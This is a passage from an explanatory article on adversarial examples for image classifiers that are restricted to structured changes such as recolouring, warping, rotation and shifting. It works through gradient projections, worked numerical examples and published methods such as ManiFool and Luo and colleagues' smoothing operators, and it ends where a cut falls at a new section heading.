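# Adversarial examples restricted to recolouring, warping and other structured image changes

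## What does it mean to restrict an adversarial example to recolouring or warping?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In most research on images, the alteration is a faint pattern of noise, and the attacker may change every pixel independently as long as the change stays under a small limit. For a structured adversarial example, the attacker may use only a family of image changes chosen in advance, such as rotations, smooth warps or remappings of colour. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gives an example in which a barely visible combination of stretching, turning and shifting led the neural network AlexNet to label a photograph of a horse as a basset, a type of dog.

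A structured attack looks for the direction in the space of pixel values that most increases a classifier's error, considering only directions that correspond to a real transformation, such as recolouring or warping. This combines two lines of research. *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) describes small rotations, shifts and changes of line thickness as directions in this space, so that a program can recognise handwritten digits despite them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a fast way to compute the direction that most increases a classifier's error.

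### Classifiers, gradients and limits

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. The loss L measures how badly those scores fit the correct label, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The adversarial gradient g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. Its entry for each pixel value gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases.

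Following g without limit would destroy the picture, so researchers limit the norm of the change to ε (epsilon). The l₂ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an l∞ limit, the best single step, to first order, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, which tends to grow with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the result of many changes, each too small to see, adding up to a large change in the output. For one ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the network's answer, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image as their network encodes it.

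Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps and after each one moves the image back to the nearest point in the permitted set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to attack networks and to train them. Their version of adversarial training is a nested problem: for each training image, find the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest, then adjust the weights w to make that largest loss small. For an image x with label y and a permitted set S, this reads

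min over w of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ].

In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", S is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. The paper restricts S to changes within an l∞ limit, though its formula also works for other sets, and names richer notions of visual similarity as a direction for later work. Structured attacks such as recolouring and warping use a different S.

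A white-box attacker knows the network's internals and can compute g, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs. The distinction matters less for families of changes with few parameters, such as rotations, because an attacker can try many rotations and keep the most damaging one.

The experiments often use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet is far larger, and its usual version has a thousand classes and images that researchers resize to a few hundred pixels on a side. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered test images, and attack success rate is the share of tested images whose prediction an attack makes wrong. Some papers include in this rate images that the model misclassified before the attack. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out,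 since an attacker could otherwise claim a success without changing the image.

### The best step inside a family

Write the family as T(x; θ), where x is the image, θ is a list of parameters and θ = 0 leaves the image alone. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, use three parameters: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. A flexible recolouring or a smooth warp needs many more. For very small parameters the change to the image is nearly linear:

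T(x; θ) ≈ x + Jθ

J is the Jacobian of T at the identity, that is, at θ = 0. It has one row per pixel value and one column per parameter, and each column records how the whole image changes when that parameter moves slightly. The columns span the tangent space, which contains every pixel change that a tiny transformation can produce. The loss then changes, to first order, by

L(T(x; θ)) − L(x) ≈ gᵀJθ

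Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020), in *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the same inner product between the gradient and the change in the image. If the pixels can change freely within an l₂ limit, the best change is a scaled copy of the gradient g, which usually looks like noise because it is calculated without reference to lighting or geometry. To avoid this, they build a subspace that contains only changes with the desired structure and project the gradient onto it.

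Which step is best depends on what the attacker holds fixed. Suppose first that the pixel change v = Jθ must have l₂ length ε. Split g into a part Pg that lies in the tangent space and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder contributes nothing, because its inner product with every permitted v is zero. The gain is therefore (Pg)ᵀv, which is largest when v points along Pg, and it then equals ε‖Pg‖. To find Pg, look for the θ that brings Jθ as close as possible to g. Setting the derivative of ‖g − Jθ‖² to zero gives JᵀJθ = Jᵀg, and so

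θ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg and Pg = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg

provided that no column of J is a combination of the others. This is the orthogonal projection of the adversarial gradient. Kanbak and colleagues use the parameter form in their algorithm ManiFool, with a minus sign because they lower the score of the correct class where the derivation above raises a loss. They then apply the true transformation with those parameters, not its linear approximation, so the image stays inside the family at every iteration.

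Now suppose the parameter vector θ must have length ρ. The same loss change equals (Jᵀg)ᵀθ, so the best θ points along Jᵀg. By the chain rule, Jᵀg is the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformation's parameters, which standard software computes by differentiating through the transformation. The gradient-based attack of Engstrom and colleagues works in this parameter space.

The two directions differ by the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹, which corrects for how strongly each parameter moves the pixels. A limit on parameter length treats one degree of rotation and one pixel of shift as equal, although they change an image by different amounts. The best step under that limit also depends on the units, so switching from degrees to radians changes it. The projection does not depend on the units, because changing them leaves the tangent space the same. The two directions agree for every possible gradient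 only if the columns of J are perpendicular and equally long. Kanbak and colleagues reject parameter length as a measure for much the same reason, while Engstrom and colleagues avoid the problem by setting each parameter's step to a hundredth of its range.

### Four pixels by hand

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), and the adversarial loss has gradient g = (3, −1, 2, −2) at x. If each pixel can change independently, a step of l₂ length 0.1 in the direction of g raises the loss by about 0.1 × √18 ≈ 0.42.

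A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so J is the single column (1, 1, 1, 1). Then Jᵀg = 3 − 1 + 2 − 2 = 2, because the negative terms from two pixels cancel most of the positive terms from the other two. The column has length 2, so the gain is 0.1 × 2/2 = 0.10.

A contrast change stretches the values away from their mean of 0.5 or squeezes them towards it. Its column is (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3), with length √0.2, or about 0.447. Jᵀg = −1.2 is negative, so the attacker gains by lowering the contrast. Cutting it by about 22% gives a gain of 0.1 × 1.2/0.447, or about 0.27.

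With both changes available, JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.2, so (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg = (0.5, −6) and the projected gradient is Pg = (2.3, 1.1, −0.1, −1.3). Its length is √8.2, about 2.86, which gives a gain of 0.29.

| Permitted change | Best pixel step of length 0.1 | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel freely | (0.071, −0.024, 0.047, −0.047) | 0.42 |
| Brightness only | (0.050, 0.050, 0.050, 0.050) | 0.10 |
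| Contrast only | (0.067, 0.022, −0.022, −0.067) | 0.27 |
| Brightness and contrast | (0.080, 0.038, −0.003, −0.045) | 0.29 |

The parameter-length rule instead follows Jᵀg = (2, −1.2), which is mostly brightening, even though brightening gains less per unit of pixel change than changing the contrast does. Scaled to a pixel length of 0.1, that step gains only 0.13, less than the projection's direction. Under a parameter length of 0.1 the ranking reverses, and Jᵀg gains 0.23 against 0.14 for the projection's direction. If the attacker now counts brightness in levels from 0 to 255, Jᵀg becomes roughly (0.008, −1.2), which is almost pure contrast, while the projection stays the same.

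The restriction looks mild in this example because there are only four pixels and two parameters. In a real image, the tangent space may have three dimensions out of 150,000. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how attack success falls as that share shrinks for random subspaces. The example is also simpler than most because it is exactly linear, while shifts and rotations are not. Simard and colleagues point out that when a figure 8 slides upwards, some pixels flip from white to black and back several times, so a single tangent direction describes the movement only near its start.

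### Pixel-wise, structured and unrestricted

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) contrasts recolouring with pixel-wise perturbation. A pixel-wise perturbation turns (x₁, …, xₙ) into (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ), with a separate δ for every pixel. A recolouring turns it into (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with one function f for the whole image, so two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. A warp instead moves existing colours to new positions. Both kinds of structured change usually come with a limit on how far their parameters can vary.

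An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that people label correctly and the model does not. It need not belong to a family of changes, stay within a norm limit or start from an existing image, and it may even come from an image generator. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) built a contest around this idea in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders submit a model that must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attacker wins with any picture that every human judge agrees plainly shows one of the two, if the model confidently gives the other. Because there may be no labelled original nearby, only people can determine the right answer.

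These settings differ in the set of images the attacker may search, but the sets overlap. The brightness step in the table above is a uniform perturbation that the pixel-wise setting also allows. A pixel-wise or structured example also counts as unrestricted in the contest's sense whenever people still agree on the label, and Brown and colleagues chose two pixel-wise attacks and one spatial attack for their warm-up round.

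Published papers use "unrestricted" more loosely than this. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameters* (2021) uses it for a warp of an existing image controlled by three points, which is a structured attack in the terms used here. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) applies it to large, visible modifications of an image. Fazlija and colleagues criticise this imprecision and offer a formal definition, but it requires an original image and a change that people do not notice, so it excludes pictures made from scratch. Readers who see "unrestricted" in a title therefore have to check what the attacker was allowed to do.

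### What a norm limit leaves out

Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image is filled with vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If the stripes shift sideways by one pixel and the pattern continues at the edge, the image looks the same to a viewer, but every pixel has flipped. The l∞ distance between the two images is 1 and the l₂ distance is √1024 = 32, both the largest possible. A blank mid-grey image is at an l∞ distance of only 0.5 and an l₂ distance of 16 from the original, so it is closer to the original in both norms than the shifted stripes are.

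Stripes are the extreme case, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that, for most images, a one-pixel shift is subtle to people but large in any such norm. Simard, Le Cun and Denker had earlier plotted this effect in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, using a handwritten 3 on a 16 by 16 grid. As they shifted the digit, its Euclidean distance from the original rose steadily, while a distance that allowed for movement along the tangent direction stayed very small up to about two pixels.

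Raising ε enough to include the shifted stripes doesn't solve the problem, because the larger set also includes the blank image and many others. Even modest limits can allow too much. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes norm-limited changes to handwritten digits that led human evaluators to change their own label. On those digits, models that were more robust to ordinary attacks tended to agree with people less often. Part of the problem, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes, is that a norm weights every pixel equally, although some pixels, such as those along edges, matter more to a viewer.

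Habit seems to explain much of the popularity of pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that 27 of 32 surveyed papers used them, half of those 27 because earlier papers had. Based on an experiment on human perception, it warns against using pixel norms, or three common substitutes, to define a small change.

The evidence is mixed on whether people overlook structured changes that are numerically as large as pixel-wise ones. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports how often participants preferred the adversarial image, with 0.5 as the ideal score. When an ordinary pixel-wise attack was enlarged to an average l∞ size of about 0.35, its score dropped from 0.497 to 0.332. The scores for the paper's colour and texture attacks fell only slightly at large norms, from 0.476 to 0.437 and from 0.433 to 0.406 respectively. But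 these scores don't measure whether participants noticed the changes. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 participants to rate images for signs of modification, and all three of the colour attacks they tested were noticeable, as were three attacks that used image generators. Restricting an attack to a named family allows a larger change with less visible effect, but it doesn't guarantee that people will miss the change, so each attack needs its own test on people.

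### Why anyone would accept the restriction

A restricted attacker is by construction weaker, at least for the same pixel budget. One reason to study such an attacker is realism. Cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre, so rotations and shifts occur without any attacker, as Engstrom and colleagues stress, whereas a carefully computed noise pattern almost never does. Deliberate attackers use structured changes too. Gilmer and colleagues cite people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally and get past automated copyright checks by cropping the picture or filming a screen. Their viewers do not mind an obvious alteration as long as they can follow the fight. The same researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and could not find a compelling example.

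That argument also weakens the case for structured attacks. In another of their examples, a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and would not stick to rotations of under 30 degrees. Structured families are therefore most realistic as models of ordinary variation, or of an attacker who must keep the content usable, and are a poor description of everything an adversary might do.

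The restriction also makes an attack a test of whether a classifier is invariant to a particular transformation. A classifier is invariant if the transformation does not change its answer, which Simard and colleagues express as a derivative of zero along the tangent directions. In the notation above, a locally invariant loss has Jᵀg = 0. In the four-pixel example, Jᵀg is 2 for brightness and −1.2 for contrast, so the loss is invariant to neither. A successful rotation attack shows that the network has not learned to disregard rotation, whereas a pixel-wise attack shows only that the network can be fooled along some direction among thousands, often one with no name.

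A zero derivative only covers tiny changes, so researchers also measure how large a transformation must be to change the network's label. Kanbak and colleagues search for the smallest transformation that fools the network and average its size over many images. They also measure how large a random transformation must be to fool the network half the time. A network can do well on this random test but badly on the worst-case search.

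Complete invariance is not the goal either, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and a classifier that still answers "6" is then wrong. Whoever defines a family of changes therefore has to set its limits. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to about a tenth of the image's width or height.

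## How is an adversarial gradient projected onto warps and recolourings?

The projection J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg is easy to compute when a family has only a few parameters. A free warp has two for every pixel, a horizontal and a vertical displacement, or 100,352 for a 224 by 224 image. Luo and colleagues wanted warps and recolourings this flexible. They also wanted to compute each one in a single step, because they planned to generate altered images throughout training and judged iterative attacks too slow for that.

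Their method scores each change by how fast it raises the loss, minus a penalty for unnatural changes, and finds the best-scoring change by inverting a matrix. For warps, the result is a smoothed version of the gradient, although they call it a projection. For recolourings, the matrix has no inverse.

### From motion to loss

Let Z(x, y, t) be the brightness at position (x, y) and time t, where t = 0 is the original image and the picture begins to flow as t grows. The derivation assumes brightness constancy: a point of the scene keeps its brightness while it moves. By the chain rule,

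Z_x ẋ + Z_y ẏ + Ż = 0

Here Z_x and Z_y are the slopes of the brightness across and down the image, ẋ and ẏ are the velocities of the point, and Ż is the rate at which a fixed pixel changes.

This equation comes from research on video. In *Determining Optical Flow*, Horn and Schunck (1981) measured Ż from successive frames and solved for the motion. Luo and colleagues instead choose the motion and compute the pixel change, Ż = −(Z_x ẋ + Z_y ẏ). For example, if a patch gets brighter towards the right, sliding it to the right darkens every fixed pixel in it.

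The loss rises at the rate gᵀŻ, the inner product of the adversarial gradient with the pixel change. Substituting for Ż gives

rate of change of loss = −(d_xᵀẋ + d_yᵀẏ), with d_x = g ⊙ Z_x and d_y = g ⊙ Z_y

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a colour image the products from the three channels add up. An entry of d_x is large where the network is sensitive to a pixel and the brightness also changes quickly there. In a perfectly flat region it is zero, since sliding a flat patch over itself does nothing. In the earlier notation, with the displacements as the parameters θ, the vector −d is simply Jᵀg.

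### A smoothing filter instead of a projection

Without limits the best motion is infinitely large, and even with a limit on size each pixel would go its own way. So Luo and colleagues penalise both size and roughness. They minimise

d_xᵀẋ + d_yᵀẏ + (α/2)(‖ẋ‖² + ‖ẏ‖²) + (β/2)(‖D_xẋ‖² + ‖D_yẋ‖² + ‖D_xẏ‖² + ‖D_yẏ‖²)

where D_x and D_y are matrices that take differences across and down the image. The roughness term is the same squared-gradient penalty that Horn and Schunck used to make their motion fields smooth. Write P = D_xᵀD_x + D_yᵀD_y and γ = β/α. Setting the derivative to zero gives d_x + α(I + γP)ẋ = 0, and therefore

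ẋ = −(1/α)(I + γP)⁻¹d_x and ẏ = −(1/α)(I + γP)⁻¹d_y

For a fixed γ, α only scales the flow field, so it acts as a step size. γ controls how smooth the field is. The algorithm then warps the image along this field, so the output is a true warp rather than a linear approximation. The penalty does not rule out folds, but a large γ makes them unlikely.

The filter (I + γP)⁻¹ shrinks a pattern more the more sharply it varies from pixel to pixel. Suppose D_x and D_y take differences between neighbouring pixels. P then sends a constant field to zero, so the filter leaves it unchanged. In a chequerboard of +1 and −1, every pixel differs by 2 from each of its four neighbours, so P multiplies the pattern by 8. With an illustrative γ of 10, the filter divides the chequerboard by 1 + 10 × 8 = 81, or very slightly less in a finite image. It divides a ripple with a wavelength of 16 pixels along one axis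 by about 2.5.

Unlike this filter, an orthogonal projection keeps some components whole and removes the others entirely, so applying it a second time changes nothing. Applying this filter twice would leave the chequerboard at 1/6,561 of its original strength.

A true projection would be nearly useless here anyway. If every pixel can move freely, warping a greyscale image can produce any small pixel change wherever the brightness has a slope. Projecting g onto the warps' tangent space therefore returns g unchanged, including its noise, except in flat areas. Only the roughness penalty makes the warp look natural.

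The projection formula also fails, because JᵀJ has no inverse. Horn and Schunck faced the same problem. Sliding a pattern along its own contours doesn't change the brightness, so one equation per pixel can't determine two components of motion. They too needed a smoothness condition to determine the remaining component.

The formula gives the best step when the attacker's budget limits the size and roughness of the displacements instead of the size of the pixel change. When γ = 0, it reduces to the parameter-length rule, which steps in the direction Jᵀg.

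A row of four pixels with values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and gradient (3, −1, 2, −2) shows the effect of smoothing. The brightness rises by 0.2 per pixel, so d_x = (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, −0.4). Without smoothing, the first and third pixels would move left and the other two right. With γ = 10 and no differences counted beyond the ends of the row, the filter turns d_x into about (0.152, 0.107, 0.093, 0.048), and the minus sign sends all four pixels left. The filter preserves the average, so the entries still add up to 0.4. For the same total length of displacement, the smooth flow raises the loss about half as fast as the unsmoothed one.

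The filter also spreads displacements from neighbouring pixels into regions where d_x is zero, such as a flat patch of sky. Along a single row with γ = 10, a displacement's influence fades by a factor of about 2.6 every three pixels.

### Recolouring while keeping the edges

For recolourings, Luo and colleagues want colours to change while contours and object boundaries stay fixed. They define the "edginess" E of a pixel, which is high when the pixel differs from its neighbours, and penalise the squared rate at which E changes. They weight that rate by 1/E so that smooth regions in particular stay smooth.

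On a pixel grid with colour channels A, B and C (red, green and blue in their experiments), let e be the combined strength of the six slopes at each pixel, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. The penalty becomes

‖M_A ż_A + M_B ż_B + M_C ż_C‖², with M_A = diag(z_Ax ÷ e)D_x + diag(z_Ay ÷ e)D_y

and likewise for B and C. Here ż_A is the change to channel A, z_Ax and z_Ay are its slopes, and ÷ divides entry by entry. Put the three blocks side by side as K = [M_A M_B M_C], which has N rows and 3N columns for an image of N pixels. The attacker then maximises gᵀż − (λ/2)‖Kż‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

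Mż = g/λ, with M = KᵀK

and Luo and colleagues write the solution as ż = (1/λ)M⁻¹g.

The intended weighting is lost in the derivation. Each row of K multiplies the six slopes by their rates of change, adds the products and divides by e. By the chain rule, the result is exactly the rate of change of e, so if edginess means e, the extra factor meant to protect smooth regions is missing. The problem is worse for a perfectly flat pixel. Its six slopes are all zero, so its row of K is zero, and the small constant that Luo and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero does not change that.

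A bigger problem is that M has no inverse. K has only N rows, so K and M = KᵀK have rank at most N. But M is a 3N by 3N matrix, so at least 2N independent recolourings carry no penalty. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is at least 2,048 dimensions out of 3,072. In general, the maximisation has no solution either. For example, adding a constant to the whole red channel changes no slopes, so it carries no penalty. Unless the red entries of g sum to zero, either raising or lowering red uniformly increases the predicted loss, and a bigger shift always increases it more.

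Uniform shifts are at least plausible recolourings, but many of the other changes with zero penalty are not. In a grey photograph, the three channels are identical, so M_A = M_B = M_C and the penalty depends only on the sum ż_A + ż_B + ż_C. Raising red and lowering green by the same amount at randomly chosen pixels produces coloured speckle. This adds no penalty, because the penalty measures only the first-order change in edge strength, which is zero here.

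### Which eigenvectors?

In practice, Luo and colleagues consider applying the full M⁻¹ too computationally demanding, so they use a singular value decomposition to keep only its leading eigenvectors, which are the eigenvectors of M with the smallest eigenvalues. For an invertible matrix, this would be a sensible approximation because M⁻¹ multiplies the part of g along each eigenvector by 1/μ, where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue of M. The directions with the smallest μ therefore dominate the result.

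Here, however, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and at least 2N eigenvectors share it. A computer returns these zeros as tiny rounding errors, which determine the order of the eigenvectors. Any rotation of the tied eigenvectors among themselves gives an equally valid set. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of M makes it invertible but raises every eigenvalue equally, so the ties remain. Luo and colleagues used the top two eigenvectors in their illustration of a recoloured cow. They don't specify how to choose among tied eigenvectors or how many eigenvectors they used in their training experiments.

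Keeping a few tied eigenvectors with equal weights is a true orthogonal projection, unlike the warp formula. But the numerical routine, rather than the stated penalty, then determines which recolourings the subspace contains. A size penalty like the one for warps would give a well-defined answer, (αI + λM)⁻¹g. As α shrinks, the direction of that answer approaches that of the projection of g onto all the free directions, including speckle. The recolouring formula probably needs a roughness penalty too.

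*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) smooths the gradient using the original image as a guide, so that the perturbation is smooth where the image is smooth, and then normalises the step. The paper compares this to projected gradient descent on perturbations that share the image's smoothness.

### What the operators cost

Both operators are square matrices whose storage grows with the square of the number of pixels. At four bytes per number, the sizes are as follows:

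| Stored object | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Warp operator, N × N | 4.2 MB | 10.1 GB |
| Recolouring operator, 3N × 3N | 37.7 MB | 90.6 GB |
| One recolouring eigenvector | 12 KB | 602 KB |
| Warp eigenvalues only | 4 KB | 201 KB |

The warp operator depends only on the image's dimensions and on γ, so one copy works for a whole dataset. The recolouring operator depends on the image, so each image needs its own. Full operators for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take up about 1.9 terabytes, though each could be reused with any network because M does not depend on the loss. Luo and colleagues call these requirements a major limitation and warn that warps of large images need extreme amounts of memory and computing time.

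For warps that cost is avoidable. If the roughness penalty counts only differences between pixels inside an n by m image, the eigenvectors of P are products of cosine waves. The computer can take the cosine transform of d_x, divide the coefficient with frequencies k and l by

1 + γ(4 sin²(πk/2n) + 4 sin²(πl/2m))

and transform back. It never forms the matrix, and it stores one divisor per pixel at most. If opposite edges of the image wrap around instead, a Fourier transform does the same job, with slightly different divisors. The cosine version suits ordinary photographs better, since it corresponds to a zero slope of the flow field at the border, which Horn and Schunck found to be the natural boundary condition for their own smoothness problem.

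Engineers in other fields use this shortcut routinely. Zhang, Ott and colleagues (2015) smooth measured surface profiles this way in *A Simple and Fast Spline Filtering Algorithm for Surface Metrology*. They report that it takes n log n operations for n data points, compared with n³ for the usual matrix factorisation. *A fast and robust interpolation filter for airborne lidar point clouds* applies the cosine transform to a similar penalty on a two-dimensional grid. Osher, Yin and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to machine learning in *Laplacian Smoothing Gradient Descent*. They use a Fourier transform to smooth the gradients that update a network's weights, with a one-dimensional version of the same operator. They note that the smoothing preserves the gradient's mean, lowers its largest entry and raises its smallest.

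Recolourings have no such shortcut because K varies from pixel to pixel with the image. But each row of K involves only a pixel and its neighbours, so an iterative solver could apply the size-penalised inverse without storing it.

### Four images

Luo and colleagues show the effect of their operators on individual photographs. For the photographs of a toy cow, a truck and a dog, they used a ResNet (a standard image-classification network) trained on ImageNet. Recolouring the toy cow lowered the network's confidence in "cow" from 87.29% to 61.16%. The network still classified the image as "cow", so the image is not an adversarial example in the strict sense.

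Two warps did change the network's label. It labelled a garbage truck correctly with 60.95% confidence before the warp, and as "minibus" with 33.90% after it. The flow had raised the back of the truck, giving it a shape that Luo and colleagues consider typical of minibuses. A redbone, a dog breed with a red coat, went from a correct label at 44.95% to "boxer" at 19.34%. Here the flow seems to have pulled a white cloth over the dog's leg, and boxers often have white patches. These explanations are plausible, but Luo and colleagues did not test them, for instance by applying the same deformation to other trucks.

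Two kinds of gradient were compared on an image of a rugby ball. An untargeted gradient lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, while a targeted one raises its confidence in a chosen wrong label. The target was "volleyball", the wrong label to which the network initially assigned the highest confidence.

| Stage | Untargeted warp | Targeted warp |
|---|---|---|
| Original | rugby ball 99.34% | rugby ball 99.34%, volleyball 0.30% |
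| After one step | rugby ball 97.94% | rugby ball 96.69%, volleyball 1.43% |
| After ten steps | ski 65.52%, rugby ball 0.18% | baseball 49.41%, rugby ball 26.43% |

The untargeted flow pushed outwards at the ball's two tips and inwards at its sides. Ten repetitions flattened the ball so much that it is doubtful whether the picture still shows a rugby ball. The targeted flow made the ball rounder. About halfway through the ten steps, "baseball" replaced "volleyball" as the network's second choice, and the method switched its target to "baseball".

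A single step thus changed the label of the two images that the network had recognised with modest confidence, but not of the two it had recognised with higher confidence. Four chosen images are too few to establish a pattern, and Luo and colleagues report no fooling rate over a test set. They also give no values of α and γ for these examples. Their test-set figures measure the accuracy of networks trained on such images, which was their aim.

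### Repeated steps along a curved family

A single step relies on a linear approximation at the original image, and repeated steps can go much further, as the rugby ball example shows. *ADef* (2018) had already used repeated steps for free warps. It approximates the gap between two labels' scores as a linear function of the displacement field, finds a small field that should close the gap, smooths it and warps the image, then repeats the process on the result until the label changes. *AutoFFS* (2026), a method for planning facial feminisation surgery, still iterates with smoothness penalties. It optimises a deformation of a patient's scan until a group of classifiers predicts the target class, with two penalties on rapid variation in the displacement.

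ManiFool, Kanbak and colleagues' algorithm, repeatedly applies a true projection. It works with families of transformations that have few parameters, such as shifts, rotations, changes of scale and projective transformations (the distortions that come from viewing a flat picture at an angle). JᵀJ is then a very small matrix, so it is easy to invert.

The set of all transformed versions of an image forms a curved surface in the space of pixel values, and the algorithm moves along this surface towards the point where the label changes. To reach a particular rival label, it works on f, the score of the original label minus the score of the rival:

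1. Compute the gradient of f at the current image, and the Jacobian J of the transformations there.
2. Take the direction u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, which gives the parameters of the projected gradient.
3. Scale u to length one, multiply it by the step size that lowers f most, and add a fixed fraction of the previous step as momentum.
4. Convert the result into an actual transformation and apply it to the current image.
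5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to the first step with the new image.

Step 4 matters because a rotation's tangent direction moves every point in a straight line, so following it for the equivalent of 30 degrees would also enlarge the picture by about 13%. Kanbak and colleagues avoid this by using the matrix exponential, which turns the same direction into a pure rotation. Step 1 matters because the pixel change that corresponds to a small rotation depends on how far the image has already turned, so the algorithm has to compute a new J each time.

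When there are many classes, ManiFool runs this search separately for each of the most probable rival labels and keeps the smallest transformation that succeeds. It measures a transformation's size by the length of its path through pixel space, divided by the image's l₂ norm. A score of 1.26 means the pixel changes along the path add up to 1.26 times that norm. The exact measure is the length of the shortest path on the curved surface, but to save time Kanbak and colleagues measure the direct route from the original to the final transformation.

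To check whether the search finds transformations close to the smallest that fool the network, they compared it with Manitest, an earlier method that explores a grid of parameter values outwards from the original image. They tested both methods against a small network on 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A lower score means the method found a smaller transformation that fooled the network.

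| Family | ManiFool score | ManiFool time | Manitest score | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Rotations and shifts | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| All three | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's transformations were up to 9% larger than Manitest's, so its scores slightly overstate a network's robustness. But it was five to ten times faster when the transformation family had three or more parameters. It is still slow for training, since one pass over 50,000 images would take about 42 hours on the same hardware at three seconds an image. This supports Luo and colleagues' complaint about iterative methods.

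ManiFool's speed did make it practical to test ImageNet networks. Kanbak and colleagues ran it on 5,000 validation images and found that within each family of networks, deeper versions withstood larger transformations. Between families, neither more layers nor more parameters always meant more robustness: ResNet-18 was less robust than the shallower VGG-16, and VGG-16 was less robust than ResNet-50, which has fewer parameters. The ranking also changed somewhat with the test, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 withstood random transformations better than the VGG networks did. These results measure how far an image must be transformed before its label changes, not the share of images that an attack can get misclassified within a fixed limit.

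Kanbak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 further on CIFAR-10 images that ManiFool had transformed. After one extra pass, the smallest transformations ManiFool found that fooled the network had grown from an average size of 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass over images with random transformations of typical ManiFool size raised the average to 1.55, and one over unaltered images left it at 1.10. Training on ManiFool's images also made the network more robust to random transformations, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6%.

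All of these numbers depend on a local search, which can stall where no small step helps even though a larger transformation would fool the network. Kanbak and colleagues added the step-size search and momentum partly to reduce this risk. For rotations, the risk is serious enough that trying many angles works better than following the gradient.

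## Can moving pixels alone fool a classifier?

Rotating and shifting an image is often enough to fool a classifier, even though the attacker chooses only an angle and two distances. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, using the most damaging rotation and shift for each image cut a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 3%. Warps that move every pixel separately fool ImageNet networks almost every time, and the largest movement in each image averages about 0.6 pixels. Networks are vulnerable partly because they shrink an image as they process it, so a shift of a single pixel can change their output.

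### The smallest change that fools a network

The first studies measured how far an image must be rotated, shifted or enlarged before a classifier changes its label. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, tested a grid of transformations with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and a tenth of the image's scale. The method works outward from the unaltered image and stops at the first grid point that changes the label. Kanbak and colleagues used it to check ManiFool.

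Manitest, like ManiFool after it, measures distance along a path through pixel space. Fawzi and Frossard chose this measure because the direct Euclidean distance from the original image can stop growing while the transformation is still getting larger. For example, once a white shape on a black background has moved clear of its old position, rotating it as well does not increase that distance.

On CIFAR-10, the best network tested had three layers and misclassified 22.7% of unaltered test images. The smallest transformation that fooled it was hardly perceptible for images of average robustness or less. The two-layer network had a similar error rate, 25.0%, but was much easier to fool. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and a classifier built from fixed filters had one of 0.8%, but the fixed-filter classifier withstood larger shifts, scoring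 2.1 against the network's 1.7. A network's accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor predictor of how much movement it tolerates.

### Three parameters and 775 tries

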